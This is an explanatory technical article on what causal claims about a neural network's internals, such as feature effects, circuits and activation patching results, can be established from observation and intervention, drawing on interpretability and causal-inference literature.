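# Which causal claims about a neural network's internals can be established from finite experiments

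## What does it mean for one part of a network to cause another?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of simple numerical steps. Training adjusts the numbers that govern these steps, and no programmer decides what each step does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out afterwards. Their findings are usually causal claims, such as that a feature drives an output, that a circuit (a subgraph of the network) performs a task, or that a network implements an algorithm. They test these claims by running the network on a limited number of inputs and changing its internal values in a limited number of ways.

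Researchers can read every internal number in a neural network, overwrite any of them and repeat the run. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) observes that no biological system allows this degree of access and control. It makes some causal questions easy to answer, though not all, and we can identify them by writing the network down as a causal model.

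### The network as a causal model

A structural causal model, a formalism developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, consists of variables and equations. Each equation gives the value of one variable as a function of its direct causes. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a network with two hidden layers as three such equations. The first hidden layer computes $H_1 = f_1(X)$ from the input $X$, the second computes $H_2 = f_2(H_1)$ from $H_1$ alone, and the last step computes the output $Y = f_3(H_2)$.

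The input is the only random quantity. Once it is set, the equations determine every other variable in order. A medical researcher building such a model has to guess the equations and allow for unmeasured influences on every variable. For a trained network, the equations are the program itself, and there are no unmeasured influences.

An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. To set $H_2$ to a value $c$, we replace the second equation with $H_2 = c$ and compute $Y = f_3(c)$. Pearl writes this as $do(H_2 := c)$ to distinguish it from observing a run in which $H_2$ happened to equal $c$. Fixing a value this way is called a hard intervention, while a soft intervention changes the equation but lets the value still vary with the input.

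For example, a small network with two hidden layers can compute twice the absolute value of a number $x$. The first hidden layer has two neurons, $A = \max(x, 0)$ and $B = \max(-x, 0)$. The second adds them, $H_2 = A + B$, and the output is $Y = 2H_2$. When $x = 3$, the output is 6, and setting $A$ to zero changes it to 0. When $x = -3$, the output is also 6, but setting $A$ to zero changes nothing because $A$ is already zero.

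*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher David Lewis's definition, under which an effect depends causally on an event if the effect would have occurred with the event and would not have occurred without it. By that standard, $A$ causes the output in one run but not in the other. The looser claim that $A$ can affect $Y$ is true but almost uninformative. As *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out, interventions on single neurons reveal a causal link to every neuron downstream, so they only reproduce the wiring diagram. A claim worth testing must also specify how large the effect is, on which inputs it occurs, and through which route.

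### A standard task and the usual tools

Much of the evidence on such claims comes from one task in one model. The model, GPT-2 small, is a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gave the model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The paper called this task indirect object identification and built the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

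The main measure is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score the model gives each possible next word (strictly, each token) before converting the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the correct name's score minus the other name's. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. The correct name's average probability was only 49%, because other words received much of the remaining probability.

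The table gives the usual terms, with an example of each from this task.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | The number or vector that a part of the network computes for a given input | The output of one attention head at the word "to" |
| Feature | A direction or subspace of activations proposed as a unit of meaning | A direction that separates sentences in which John gives from those in which Mary gives |
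| Probe | A simple classifier that predicts a property from activations | A linear classifier that predicts the repeated name from the activations of layer 6 |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | A model trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary | A dictionary direction that is active only on repeated names |
| Ablation | An intervention that removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero, to its average or to a value from another input | Setting a head's output to zero and recording the logit difference |
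| Activation patching | An intervention that copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another | Copying a head's output from the sentence in which Mary gives into the one in which John gives |
| Steering | An intervention that adds a chosen direction to the activations | Adding a "John" direction to raise the score of "John" |

Probes and SAEs describe activations, but by themselves they can't show what would happen if the activations changed. The other three tools do change activations, and the experimenter must choose how. Wang and colleagues found that setting heads' outputs to zero gave noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may depend on a head's usual output as a constant. They instead replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes the information about which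 name occurs twice but keeps the information that a name belongs in that position. "Removing a head" can therefore mean different experiments, depending on what replaces the head's output.

### What complete access leaves open

The result of any single intervention on a single run can be computed exactly. The causal literature calls a full setting of the outside variables a context. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) describes how to obtain every other value from the context by applying the equations in turn. For a network, the context is the input. Even so, four things remain uncertain.

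One is the average effect over inputs that nobody ran. In the small network above, ablating $A$ lowers the output by 6 when $x = 3$ and by 0 when $x = -3$. If the two inputs are equally common, the average effect is 3. If nine inputs in ten are 3 and the rest are -3, it is 5.4. No single run measures this average, which depends on both the network and how often each input occurs.

Another is the effect of interventions that nobody tried. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are $2^{144}$ (about $2 \times 10^{43}$) sets of heads that one could ablate. The effect of ablating a set is not simply the sum of the effects of ablating each head alone. For example, Wang and colleagues found backup heads that copy the correct name to the output only when the heads that normally do so are disabled, and nothing in the undisturbed runs showed that they would do this.

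The choice of variables also affects which causal statements are true. Neurons, heads and layers are the parts that the designers built, but Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks do not naturally decompose into these parts, because single neurons and single attention heads respond to several unrelated things. Researchers may prefer to use directions or subspaces as variables. In the small network, replace $A$ and $B$ with their sum, which equals the size of $x$, and their difference, which equals $x$ itself. The new pair carries the same information as the old one. Both $A$ and $B$ affect the output, but of the two new variables only the size does, since $Y$ is twice the size whatever the signed value is.

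The last question is whether a simpler description of the network is the right one. Mueller and colleagues treat the full computation graph as a complete causal graph of the network, but add that it is too large for anyone to read. Explanations therefore compress it. For instance, Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 small finds all the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the other. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), every network has a trivial causal model with a single hidden variable that holds the whole output, and any richer model can be turned into others by changing a variable's coordinates or adding a variable that does nothing. All of these models reproduce the network's outputs, so a researcher needs another criterion to choose between them, as well as a rule for translating activations into the variables of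 the simpler description.

### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and evidence from one level is generally not enough to answer a question at the next. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to interpretability and argues that researchers should state which level a claim belongs to. Its running example is refusal, when a language model declines a harmful request.

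At the level of association, the researcher records activations $h$ on many prompts and tests whether they predict refusal $y$, that is, whether $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. A positive result supports the claim that one can decode refusal from this layer, but not that the layer computes refusal or that the model represents refusal there. An earlier layer might encode a confounder, something other than refusal that affects both the activations and whether the model refuses.

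At the level of intervention, the researcher overwrites the activations with a chosen value $\tilde{h}$ and compares the resulting refusal rate, $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$, with the ordinary rate. This can establish that changing these activations changes refusal under the test conditions. It does not establish that they are the model's only refusal mechanism, since other pathways may also produce refusal, or that the result will hold for new kinds of jailbreak (prompts that trick a model into complying).

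A counterfactual question is about one recorded run. Suppose a model failed to refuse a prompt $x_0$. Would it have refused if its activations had been $\tilde{h}$? The answer, $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde{h}}(x_0)$, applies to that run, but extending it to other prompts requires further assumptions.

Pearl's recipe for counterfactuals has three steps, which Joshi and colleagues illustrate with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the output "Paris". The first step, abduction, is to infer the outside factors that produced the observed run. The second, action, is to make the change, here by giving layer 5 the activation it has on "The Colosseum is in". The third, prediction, is to compute the new output with the outside factors held fixed. In medicine, abduction is difficult because nobody can record everything about a patient, and the same patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. In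 a deterministic network, abduction is trivial because the prompt is the only outside factor and the researcher knows it. The researcher can rerun the prompt with the edit and observe the new output. The average effect of the edit is the mean of its effects on individual prompts.

Joshi and colleagues nevertheless call counterfactual claims "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". These are claims about what the network would have output for the same prompt under an intervention that nobody observed. They argue that ordinary activation patching performs the action step but lacks the structural model that the other two steps require. This view is too strong when the prompt is recorded and the edit is fully specified, because the network is its own structural model and anyone can run the edit. Joshi and colleagues also list as an open question when patching and counterfactual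 reasoning coincide in transformers such as GPT-2.

Their verdict is more persuasive when a claim does not specify the edit. To test "Had the model recognised the request as harmful, it would have refused", someone must first say which activations amount to recognising harm, and rerunning the network cannot determine that. Even a steering direction that produces refusals may mix several concepts. Claims of necessity have a similar gap. Whether "Without this head the model would not have answered Mary" is true may depend on whether the experimenter lets the backup heads respond to the loss or freezes them. One could also leave the head alone and change the input until the head's value changes. *The Tangled Web They Weave* carries out the three steps this way, letting the unchanged network recompute from the new input. Each version can be computed, but the English sentence does not specify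 which one is meant.

Sampling adds a smaller complication. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, notes that everyone accepts rerunning as the correct method when the model is deterministic, which a temperature of zero achieves at least approximately. At higher temperatures, the model draws each word at random. For this case, Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues hold the random draws fixed between the real and the imagined run, which favours outputs close to the original. Beckers argues for plain rerunning in general, with closeness added as a condition only when the purpose requires it. The dispute doesn't affect experiments that use the logit difference, because the model computes the logits before any word is drawn.

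To estimate how often published claims go beyond their evidence, Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 50 papers, comparing the level of evidence each method provides with the level the wording implies. The wording implied a higher level in 53.5% of 185 scored claims, or in 47% when they excluded cases that rested only on conventional phrases. A language model did the main annotation, and agreement among the seven models that classified the claims was moderate (0.56 for the level of the wording, where 1 is perfect). The figure also depends on a debatable rule that counted phrases such as "the circuit" as counterfactual because they imply uniqueness. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers treat uniqueness as separate from the level of evidence, which seems the better view.

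### Identification and estimation

An estimand is the exact quantity that an experiment is meant to estimate. For many experiments on networks it has the form that Asiaee gives:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D},\; I \sim \Pi}\,[S(X, I)]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs, $\Pi$ the rule for choosing interventions, and $S$ a score such as the change in logit difference. Altering $\mathcal{D}$ or $\Pi$ alters the quantity itself, as the small network showed when its average effect moved from 3 to 5.4.

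An estimand is identifiable if the stated kind of evidence and the stated assumptions would together determine its value given unlimited data. Estimation is approximating that value with the data at hand. The average $\theta$ is identifiable once the researcher has declared $\mathcal{D}$ and $\Pi$ and can draw from both. The remaining error is sampling error, which more runs reduce.

A researcher who sees only the small network's inputs and outputs cannot tell whether it adds $A$ and $B$ or squares $x$ and takes the root. Both give identical outputs for every $x$, so more runs would not help. The two hypotheses belong to one equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that cannot be distinguished using the permitted evidence. Looking inside and intervening on the neurons would distinguish them immediately. It still would not show whether the "real" variables of the first layer are $A$ and $B$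 or size and signed value, because every experiment in one set of coordinates can be translated exactly into the other.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this into a general definition. An interpretability task consists of a distribution of causal questions, a set of admissible explanations and a measure of error. It is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. If several explanations share the lowest error, the researcher should report all of them. A narrower confidence interval does not help choose among them, but a richer set of interventions may. Restricting the admissible explanations may also help, but the researcher should report the restriction as an assumption. The paper also lists two failures distinct from sampling error and non-identifiability. The best admissible explanation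 may fit the network badly, or the experiment may have measured something other than what the claim is about. An example of the second is treating a successful probe as proof that the network computes with the property the probe decodes.

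## What can be learned by observing activations alone?

Suppose a network computes two activations from an input $x$, $a = x$ and $b = x$, and outputs $y = b$. A researcher who records $a$ and $y$ finds a perfect correlation on any number of inputs. But setting $a$ to another value does not change $y$, because $y$ is computed only from $b$, while setting $b$ to 5 makes $y$ equal 5.

The usual statistical remedy is to adjust for $b$ by comparing inputs that share a value of $b$ and checking whether $y$ still varies with $a$. Here no two inputs share a value of $b$ and differ in $a$. A regression on both activations fails for the same reason. The formula $y = wa + (1-w)b$ fits perfectly for every weight $w$, so the data don't determine how much $y$ depends on each activation. Since $a$ and $b$ are equal on every input, the effect of setting $a$ is not identifiable from these observations, and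 more inputs or a more flexible method would not help.

Now let $x$ be 1 or -1 with equal probability, and suppose some other part of the input flips the sign of $a$ in 1% of cases. Of 10,000 inputs, about 100 distinguish the effect of $a$ from that of $b$, and on all of them the output follows $b$. In this small network, one such input would be enough to show which of the two the output depends on. In a real network, the output also depends on variables left out of the analysis, which act as noise, so the number of such inputs matters. The correlation between $a$ and $b$ is 0.98, which makes the standard error of $a$'s estimated effect about five times as large as if the two varied independently. The 100 inputs may also be unusual, because whatever flips $a$ might change other parts of the computation too.

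### Complete records and missing overlap

The input confounds every pair of activations in a network, since all of them depend on it. The researcher can record the input, but adjustment also requires overlap, meaning that the data must contain cases where the suspected cause varies while the confounders stay fixed.

The formula for adjustment shows why. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, consider a cause $X$ that is either 0 or 1, an outcome $Y$ and a confounder $Z$. The average effect of $X$ is

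$$\theta = \sum_z \big[\,\mathbb{E}(Y \mid X=1, Z=z) - \mathbb{E}(Y \mid X=0, Z=z)\,\big]\,P(Z=z).$$

If $Z$ is the whole input to a deterministic network, each value $z$ determines whether $X=1$ or $X=0$, so for each $z$ one of the two expectations is undefined.

If the output depends on the input only through one layer, a researcher can estimate the effect of one activation in that layer by adjusting for the others instead of the whole input. But the data must then contain inputs on which that activation varies while hundreds or thousands of others stay fixed. Otherwise the researcher has to assume a simple form for the effect, such as a straight line. The same problem arises for concepts. Joshi and colleagues point out that testing whether a representation of sentiment varies independently of topic requires texts in which one changes and the other does not.

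Hidden confounding returns when the researcher keeps only some of the features. An SAE's reconstruction error is the part of the activations that its dictionary fails to capture. Suppose the dictionary has a feature for $a$ but none for $b$, so that $b$ ends up in the error. A researcher who drops the error sees that $a$ predicts $y$ perfectly and cannot adjust for $b$. Keeping all the features and the error avoids this problem but removes the overlap.

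### Causal discovery from observations

Statisticians have developed algorithms designed to recover causal structure without interventions. They represent the structure as a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and they infer the graph from tests of conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once we know the third, learning one gives no further information about the other.

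For example, in the chain $A \to B \to C$, $A$ and $C$ are correlated but become independent given $B$. The reversed chain $A \leftarrow B \leftarrow C$ and the fork $A \leftarrow B \to C$ produce the same pattern. In the graph $A \to B \leftarrow C$, $A$ and $C$ are independent but become dependent given $B$. (If $B = A + C$, knowing $A$ and $B$ is enough to work out $C$.) Observation can therefore distinguish this last graph from the other three, but it can't distinguish those three from one another, so they form an equivalence class. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2012) describes the general case. Under suitable assumptions, the data determine which variables are directly linked and where two unlinked variables point into the same third one. The direction of other links may remain unknown.

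A standard method, the PC algorithm, starts with a link between every pair of variables and deletes a link whenever the pair is independent given some set of other variables. PC assumes that there are no unmeasured common causes. Spirtes and Zhang (2014) note in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* that the FCI algorithm ("fast causal inference") does not make this assumption. FCI marks the links that an unmeasured common cause could explain.

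Conditional independence can sometimes establish causation even when there are hidden causes. Robins and colleagues give an example in which $X$ comes before $Y$ and $Y$ before $Z$, every pair is correlated, and $X$ and $Z$ are independent given $Y$. If a hidden cause affected both $Y$ and $Z$, then $X$ and that hidden cause would both point into $Y$, and conditioning on $Y$ would make $X$ and $Z$ dependent. Since $X$ and $Z$ are independent given $Y$, the correlation between $Y$ and $Z$ must come from an effect of $Y$ on $Z$.

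These inferences rest on several assumptions, which a deterministic network meets to different degrees.

| Assumption | What it requires | Does a deterministic network meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| No loops | No variable affects itself through others | Yes, within a single pass from input to output |
| Markov condition | Given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything it does not affect | Yes, if the graph includes the input and every activation involved |
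| No hidden common causes (PC only) | The data include every variable that affects two or more of the others | Only if the researcher records everything relevant |
| No-cancellation assumption | The data show no independence beyond what the graph implies | No, wherever some recorded activations exactly determine others |
| Independent samples | Each input is a separate draw from one distribution | Yes, if the researcher draws them that way |

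The no-cancellation assumption, which the causal-discovery literature calls faithfulness, fails in the opening example although nothing there cancels. Once we know $a$, we know both $b$ and $y$, so learning one adds no information about the other. The test therefore finds $b$ and $y$ independent given $a$, even though $b$ is the only direct cause of $y$. Likewise, $a$ and $y$ are independent given $b$, and $a$ and $b$ are independent given $y$. A procedure that tries every conditioning set would delete all three links and leave three perfectly correlated variables unconnected. FCI deletes links by the same rule, so allowing for hidden causes does not solve this problem.

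Recording only a few features avoids exact determinism, because the rest of the network then behaves like noise. But this noise comes from the same input as the recorded features, so it introduces hidden common causes. A careful algorithm then often gives no answer. Robins and colleagues explain that when $X$ precedes $Y$ and a common cause may be hidden, independence supports the conclusion that $X$ has no effect on $Y$, but correlation supports no conclusion.

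### Near-cancellations in finite samples

The assumption gets its name from cases in which two routes offset each other. In an example from Robins and colleagues, $X$ is the number of cigarettes a person smokes in a year, $Y$ is a measure of later disease, and $Z$ stands for their hidden common causes. All three are normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and they obey

$$X = pZ + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = qX + rZ + \varepsilon_Y,$$

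where the $\varepsilon$ terms are independent noise. The correlation between $X$ and $Y$ is $q + pr$. With $q = 0.72$, $p = 0.9$ and $r = -0.8$, it is exactly zero even though smoking has a large effect.

The standard defence of the no-cancellation assumption is that coefficients drawn at random from a continuous range have probability zero of cancelling exactly. This defence is weaker for a neural network, because training selects the weights and could favour ones that offset one another.

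Near-cancellation can hide an effect even if the defence holds. With $r = -0.79$, the correlation is 0.009, while the effect is still 0.72. In 10,000 samples, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.01, so the variables look independent. A larger sample would reveal the correlation, but $r = -0.799$ would shrink it to 0.0009, and detecting that would take about a hundred times as many samples.

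A test is pointwise consistent if, for any fixed truth, its error rate falls to zero as the sample grows. It is uniformly consistent if a single sample size can guarantee a low error rate for every possible truth with an effect above some chosen minimum. Robins and colleagues proved that when $Z$ is hidden, the no-cancellation assumption allows pointwise consistent tests of whether $X$ affects $Y$ but no uniformly consistent ones, so no sample size guarantees a low error rate. They also proved that no valid confidence interval for the effect is guaranteed to narrow to the true value as the sample grows.

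Uniformly consistent tests exist if the researcher records $Z$, the data have overlap, and $Z$ takes a limited number of values. Robins and colleagues add that the tests need further assumptions, such as smoothness, if $Z$ is continuous or its number of values grows with the sample. The inputs to a language model are far too varied to avoid this requirement. Randomising $X$ also restores uniform consistency because it cuts the arrow from $Z$ to $X$, as does overwriting an activation in a network.

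One way to avoid interventions is to rule out near-cancellations as well as exact ones, by assuming that every correlation the graph allows is larger than some threshold $\lambda$. Uhler and colleagues calculated how often this stronger assumption fails in linear models with Gaussian noise when each arrow's strength is drawn uniformly between -1 and 1. For the correlations that the PC algorithm relies on, the share of models that violate it is at least $1-(1-\lambda)^m$, where $m$ depends on the shape of the graph. With ten variables and $\lambda = 0.01$, roughly the smallest correlation that 10,000 samples can detect, the share is at least 8.6% for a tree ($m = 9$) and at least 24.5% for a single ring of links ($m = 28$). It exceeds 99.99% when one variable feeds eight others that all feed a tenth ($m = 1{,}032$). This last graph has the shape of a layer with eight hidden units, where many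 parallel routes can offset one another.

Researchers know the order of a network's layers, but this alone does not solve the problem, because the negative result of Robins and colleagues already assumes a known order. Uhler and colleagues note that the problem disappears in a three-variable model with a known order, where each arrow needs only one direct test. Their model, however, includes every relevant variable and gives each one its own noise, while activations in a deterministic network have no noise of their own. Spirtes and Zhang obtained a uniformly consistent estimator from a different assumption, which limits near-cancellation among triples of directly linked variables, but observation alone cannot confirm that a network satisfies it.

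### Discovery scores and intervention effects

Most researchers who work with SAEs use simpler statistics instead of these algorithms. They rank features by how strongly their activations vary with a behaviour, then steer or ablate the top-ranked features. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, examined whether such rankings predict the effects of the interventions.

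Their estimand is the effect of a small change, which they call the attribution:

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big].$$

Here $H$ is the vector of activations, $F(H)$ is the output score, and $\Delta(H)$ is the intervention's change to the activations. The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ measures how the score responds to a tiny change in each activation. The formula assumes that the score keeps changing at the same rate, so it may be wrong for large changes.

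Proposition 1 in the paper states that observational scores generally do not identify this quantity. The proof is easiest to follow with two prompts, whose activations are $x_1$ and $x_2$. Choose a direction $v$ at right angles to $x_1 - x_2$ and replace $F$ with

$$F_t(x) = F(x) + t\,v^\top(x - x_1).$$

The added term is zero at both prompts, so every correlation, probe and discovery score stays the same. But it changes the attribution of a steering edit of size $\varepsilon$ along $v$ by $\varepsilon t$, where $t$ can be any number. With more prompts, the argument applies to any intervention whose average edit lies outside the span of the differences between observed activations. In these cases, the data determine neither the size nor the sign of the effect.

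The proof assumes that adding a linear function to a possible response gives another possible response. Trained networks may be more constrained than this, but limiting how sharply the response can bend would not change the result, because adding a linear function leaves the bending unchanged. Researchers with full access to the network can compute the gradient directly, with one backward pass per prompt. So the proposition limits only what scores based on activations and outputs can establish.

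In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the median share of a steering edit's length outside the span was above 99.9% for every model. They grouped prompts that shared a task, an answer and a length, and no evaluation group had more than 11 prompts. A group of 11 spans at most ten directions, while the activations had at least 768 dimensions at each position in the text. Larger groups would cover more directions, so the 99.9% figure is specific to these experiments.

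The paper also explains why a probe's prediction can differ from the attribution. A linear probe fits a slope between a feature's activation and the output, and the predicted change is this slope multiplied by the size of the edit. The prediction's error is exactly the sum of three terms. The first arises when the response is curved, because the slope across prompts can then differ from the average local slope. The second is omitted-variable bias, which arises because the slope reflects everything that varies with the feature, while the edit changes only the feature. This bias is the only source of error in the opening example, where the predicted change is 1 and the true effect is 0. The third applies to ablations, where the size of the edit and the sensitivity of the output may vary together across prompts.

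Guo and colleagues tested four language models, each with an SAE at one layer, on eleven tasks that included country capitals, arithmetic and indirect object identification. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and 1,755 others for evaluation. Their main discovery method, FDFI, measures feature importance, allowing for correlations between features. The table compares the predictions of a probe on the prompt's last position with those of the gradient.

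| Model | Attribution as a share of the probe's slope (median) | Ablations whose sign the gradient predicted | Ablations whose sign the probe predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The probe often gets the sign of an effect wrong, partly because of its design. If a feature is inactive at the last position, the probe predicts no change, and the paper counts that as a wrong sign. Probes that averaged over positions mostly avoided this problem but still overstated the size of the effects. For small steering steps, the gradient predicted the measured response almost exactly. For steering at five times a feature's highest observed activation, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half the size of the response for most features.

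A feature that FDFI ranks highly can have less effect on the output than one it ranks far lower. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Of the 39 features FDFI selected for this task, ablating the one ranked first raised the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. The gradient predicted both changes closely: 0.012 against a measured 0.015 for the first feature, and 0.224 against 0.201 for the 23rd, in standard deviations of the log-probability. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results, using a rule that required features selected by attribution to have the larger effect, so it does not show how often such mismatches occur.

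Their comparison on held-out prompts is better evidence. They ablated sets of up to ten features in 28 combinations of model and task. In all 28, sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects than sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe slope. Some advantage was expected, since attribution is designed to estimate the size of the effect. Attribution also did better than FDFI in 23 of the 28, but the interval for the average difference included zero once it allowed for variation between tasks. A good observational score may therefore find useful features even though it does not identify their effects.

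### Models that agree on every observation

Whole models can also agree on observed data but differ under intervention. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained networks on images of three handwritten digits. The first digit selected the left of the other two if it was below 5, and the right one otherwise. The correct label was 1 if the selected digit was at least 5. In the training images, large digits were close to red and small ones close to green, so a rule based on colour gave the same labels as a rule based on shape. Networks trained on up to 60,000 images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited single digits, the networks disagreed with the shape rule on 26% of the edits, as often as the colour rule does. When one digit in ten had a random colour,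 this error fell to 3% as the training set grew.

Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that this problem affects every observational method. If two candidate models fit all the data but respond differently to an intervention, any single prediction of the response must be wrong for at least one of them, by at least half the difference between their responses. This minimum error depends only on which situations the data contain, not on how often they occur, so repeating observations does not lower it. For the colour-based networks, it was 0.16 in the expected output probability.

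When several candidate models fit the data, one remedy is to keep them all and run an intervention for which two of them predict different results. The experimenter discards the candidates that the result contradicts and repeats the process until all remaining candidates predict the same result for every permitted intervention within a resource limit. If the true model was among the original candidates, each remaining candidate correctly predicts the results of all these interventions, including those nobody ran. For continuous outputs, the predictions are correct to within a chosen tolerance. The process does not establish which remaining candidate is the true model.

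Khanzadeh and colleagues audited 18 networks on ten images each. For the 15 networks that the candidate models could describe, certification took an average of 13.6 interventions per image. The candidates included the true model for 96% of these images, and all 1,728 runs on those images ended with a correct certificate. For the remaining images, 12% of the certificates were wrong.

The other three of the 18 networks had a unit for the pointer that was important in every candidate but unused by the network. When the researchers could intervene on this unit, under the loosest limit they set on interventions, 97% of runs ended with a false certificate. The candidates did not differ on this unit, so the procedure had no basis for testing it. Twenty random interventions exposed 69% of these false certificates. The audit was easier than most because the networks had one known unit for each digit,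 while a language model has no such known units.

### What observation does establish

If a probe predicts a property on new inputs, the property is decodable, meaning that the activations contain the information in a form the probe can read, at least for inputs of that kind. A written description of an SAE feature may similarly predict which texts activate it. Joshi and colleagues point out that this doesn't confirm that the feature has any causal role or that no other dictionary would fit, and that such descriptions can score well even on random structure.

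Prediction can be useful without a causal claim. If $a$ matches $y$ on 99% of inputs, a monitor that reads $a$ will be right 99% of the time, whether or not the network uses $a$. The monitor will become less accurate if $a$ and $b$ differ more often on new inputs. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which a probe was accurate but steering along the probe's direction did not reliably change behaviour.

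Observation, combined with the known wiring, can also rule out some explanations. An activation that stays constant over a set of inputs cannot explain why the outputs differ within that set, although changing it might still affect all of them. If all information must pass through one layer, and that layer has identical activations on two inputs, the outputs must also be identical. A linear probe's failure establishes much less, because the information may be present in a form the probe cannot detect.

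Finally, observation narrows down what to test. The SAE for Gemma-2-9B has 131,072 features, and FDFI reduced these to 39 for the task that included the prompt about Turkey. Ablating only the top-ranked feature would have made the list look useless, but ablating all 39 in turn would have found the one at rank 23.

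## What does changing one component measure?

When a researcher overwrites an activation, its value no longer depends on the input, which removes the confounding that limits observation. The experiment measures a difference between two runs of the network. How to interpret that difference depends on the value the researcher put in and on what the rest of the network was computing.

Statisticians call a variable that lies between a cause and its effect a mediator. Robins and Greenland (1992) and Pearl (2001) worked out how to measure the part of an effect that passes through one, and Mueller and colleagues apply the idea to networks. Let $m$ be a measure of the output, such as the logit difference, and let $z$ be a component that takes the value $z_1$ when the network runs normally on input $x$. The indirect effect of replacing $z_1$ with $z_2$ is

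$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z := z_2)).$$

The first term comes from the ordinary run and the second from the run with the intervention.

### Corrupting and restoring

Activation patching takes $z_2$ from a second input. Suppose the clean input $x$ is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The corrupted input $x'$ has the same wording but three unrelated names, so no name occurs twice. Let $Y(x)$ be the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" on $x$, and let $Y(x, M(x'))$ be the same difference when the network runs on $x$ but component $M$ has its activation from $x'$.

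To corrupt one component (also called noising), researchers run the network on the corrupted input $x'$ and store the component's value, $M(x')$. They then run it on the clean input $x$, replace $M$ with the stored value, and recompute the later layers. The corruption effect is the fall in the output, $Y(x) - Y(x, M(x'))$.

Restoring one component, or denoising, reverses the roles. The researcher stores $M(x)$ from the clean run, inserts it into a run on the corrupted input, and measures the rise, $Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x')$. Dividing this restoration effect by the whole difference between the two inputs gives the normalised recovery score:

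$$R = \frac{Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x')}{Y(x) - Y(x')}.$$

For example, if the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and restoring a head raises it to 0.7, the head's recovery score is 20%. A score can be negative or above 100%, and the scores of different components need not add up to 100%. When the two inputs produce almost the same output, the denominator is close to zero and the score is unreliable.

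The score also depends on the output measure. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes patching the MLPs (the blocks that alternate with attention layers) of GPT-2 XL on factual prompts. The last word-piece of the subject looked more important when the researchers measured probability instead of logit difference.

### Zero, mean and resampled values

The value that replaces a component's output determines what the experiment measures. Suppose a head writes the number $5 + s$, where $s$ is 1 on sentences whose answer is Mary and -1 on sentences whose answer is John. Both kinds of sentence are equally common, and the network's output equals the head's number. On a Mary sentence, the head writes 6. Replacing that 6 with zero lowers the output by 6, replacing it with the head's average of 5 lowers the output by 1, and replacing it with the 4 from a John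 sentence lowers the output by 2.

Zero ablation measures the effect of everything the head writes, which here is mostly the constant 5. Mean ablation measures the effect of the difference between the head's value on this sentence and its average value. Copying the value from a John sentence measures the effect of the difference between two particular sentences. If the researcher resamples, copying the value from a random sentence, half the draws change nothing and the output falls by 1 on average, the same as for mean ablation. Resampling and mean ablation agree only because the output is linear in the head's value. If the output were the square of that value, mean ablation would lower it by 11 and resampling would lower it by 10 on average.

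*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) prefers values copied from other inputs over zeros and averages, because zeros and averages can take a network too far from activations it could actually have. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, makes an exception for SAE features, whose usual value is zero.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) put all these replacements on one scale. They pair each true statement with a false one that differs only in the asserted fact. A dose of 1 is the component's value on the given prompt, -1 is its value on the partner prompt, and 0 is the midpoint. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, setting it to zero gives a dose of -2. Zeroing the neuron therefore does more than remove the signal, because it moves the activation past its value on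 the false statement.

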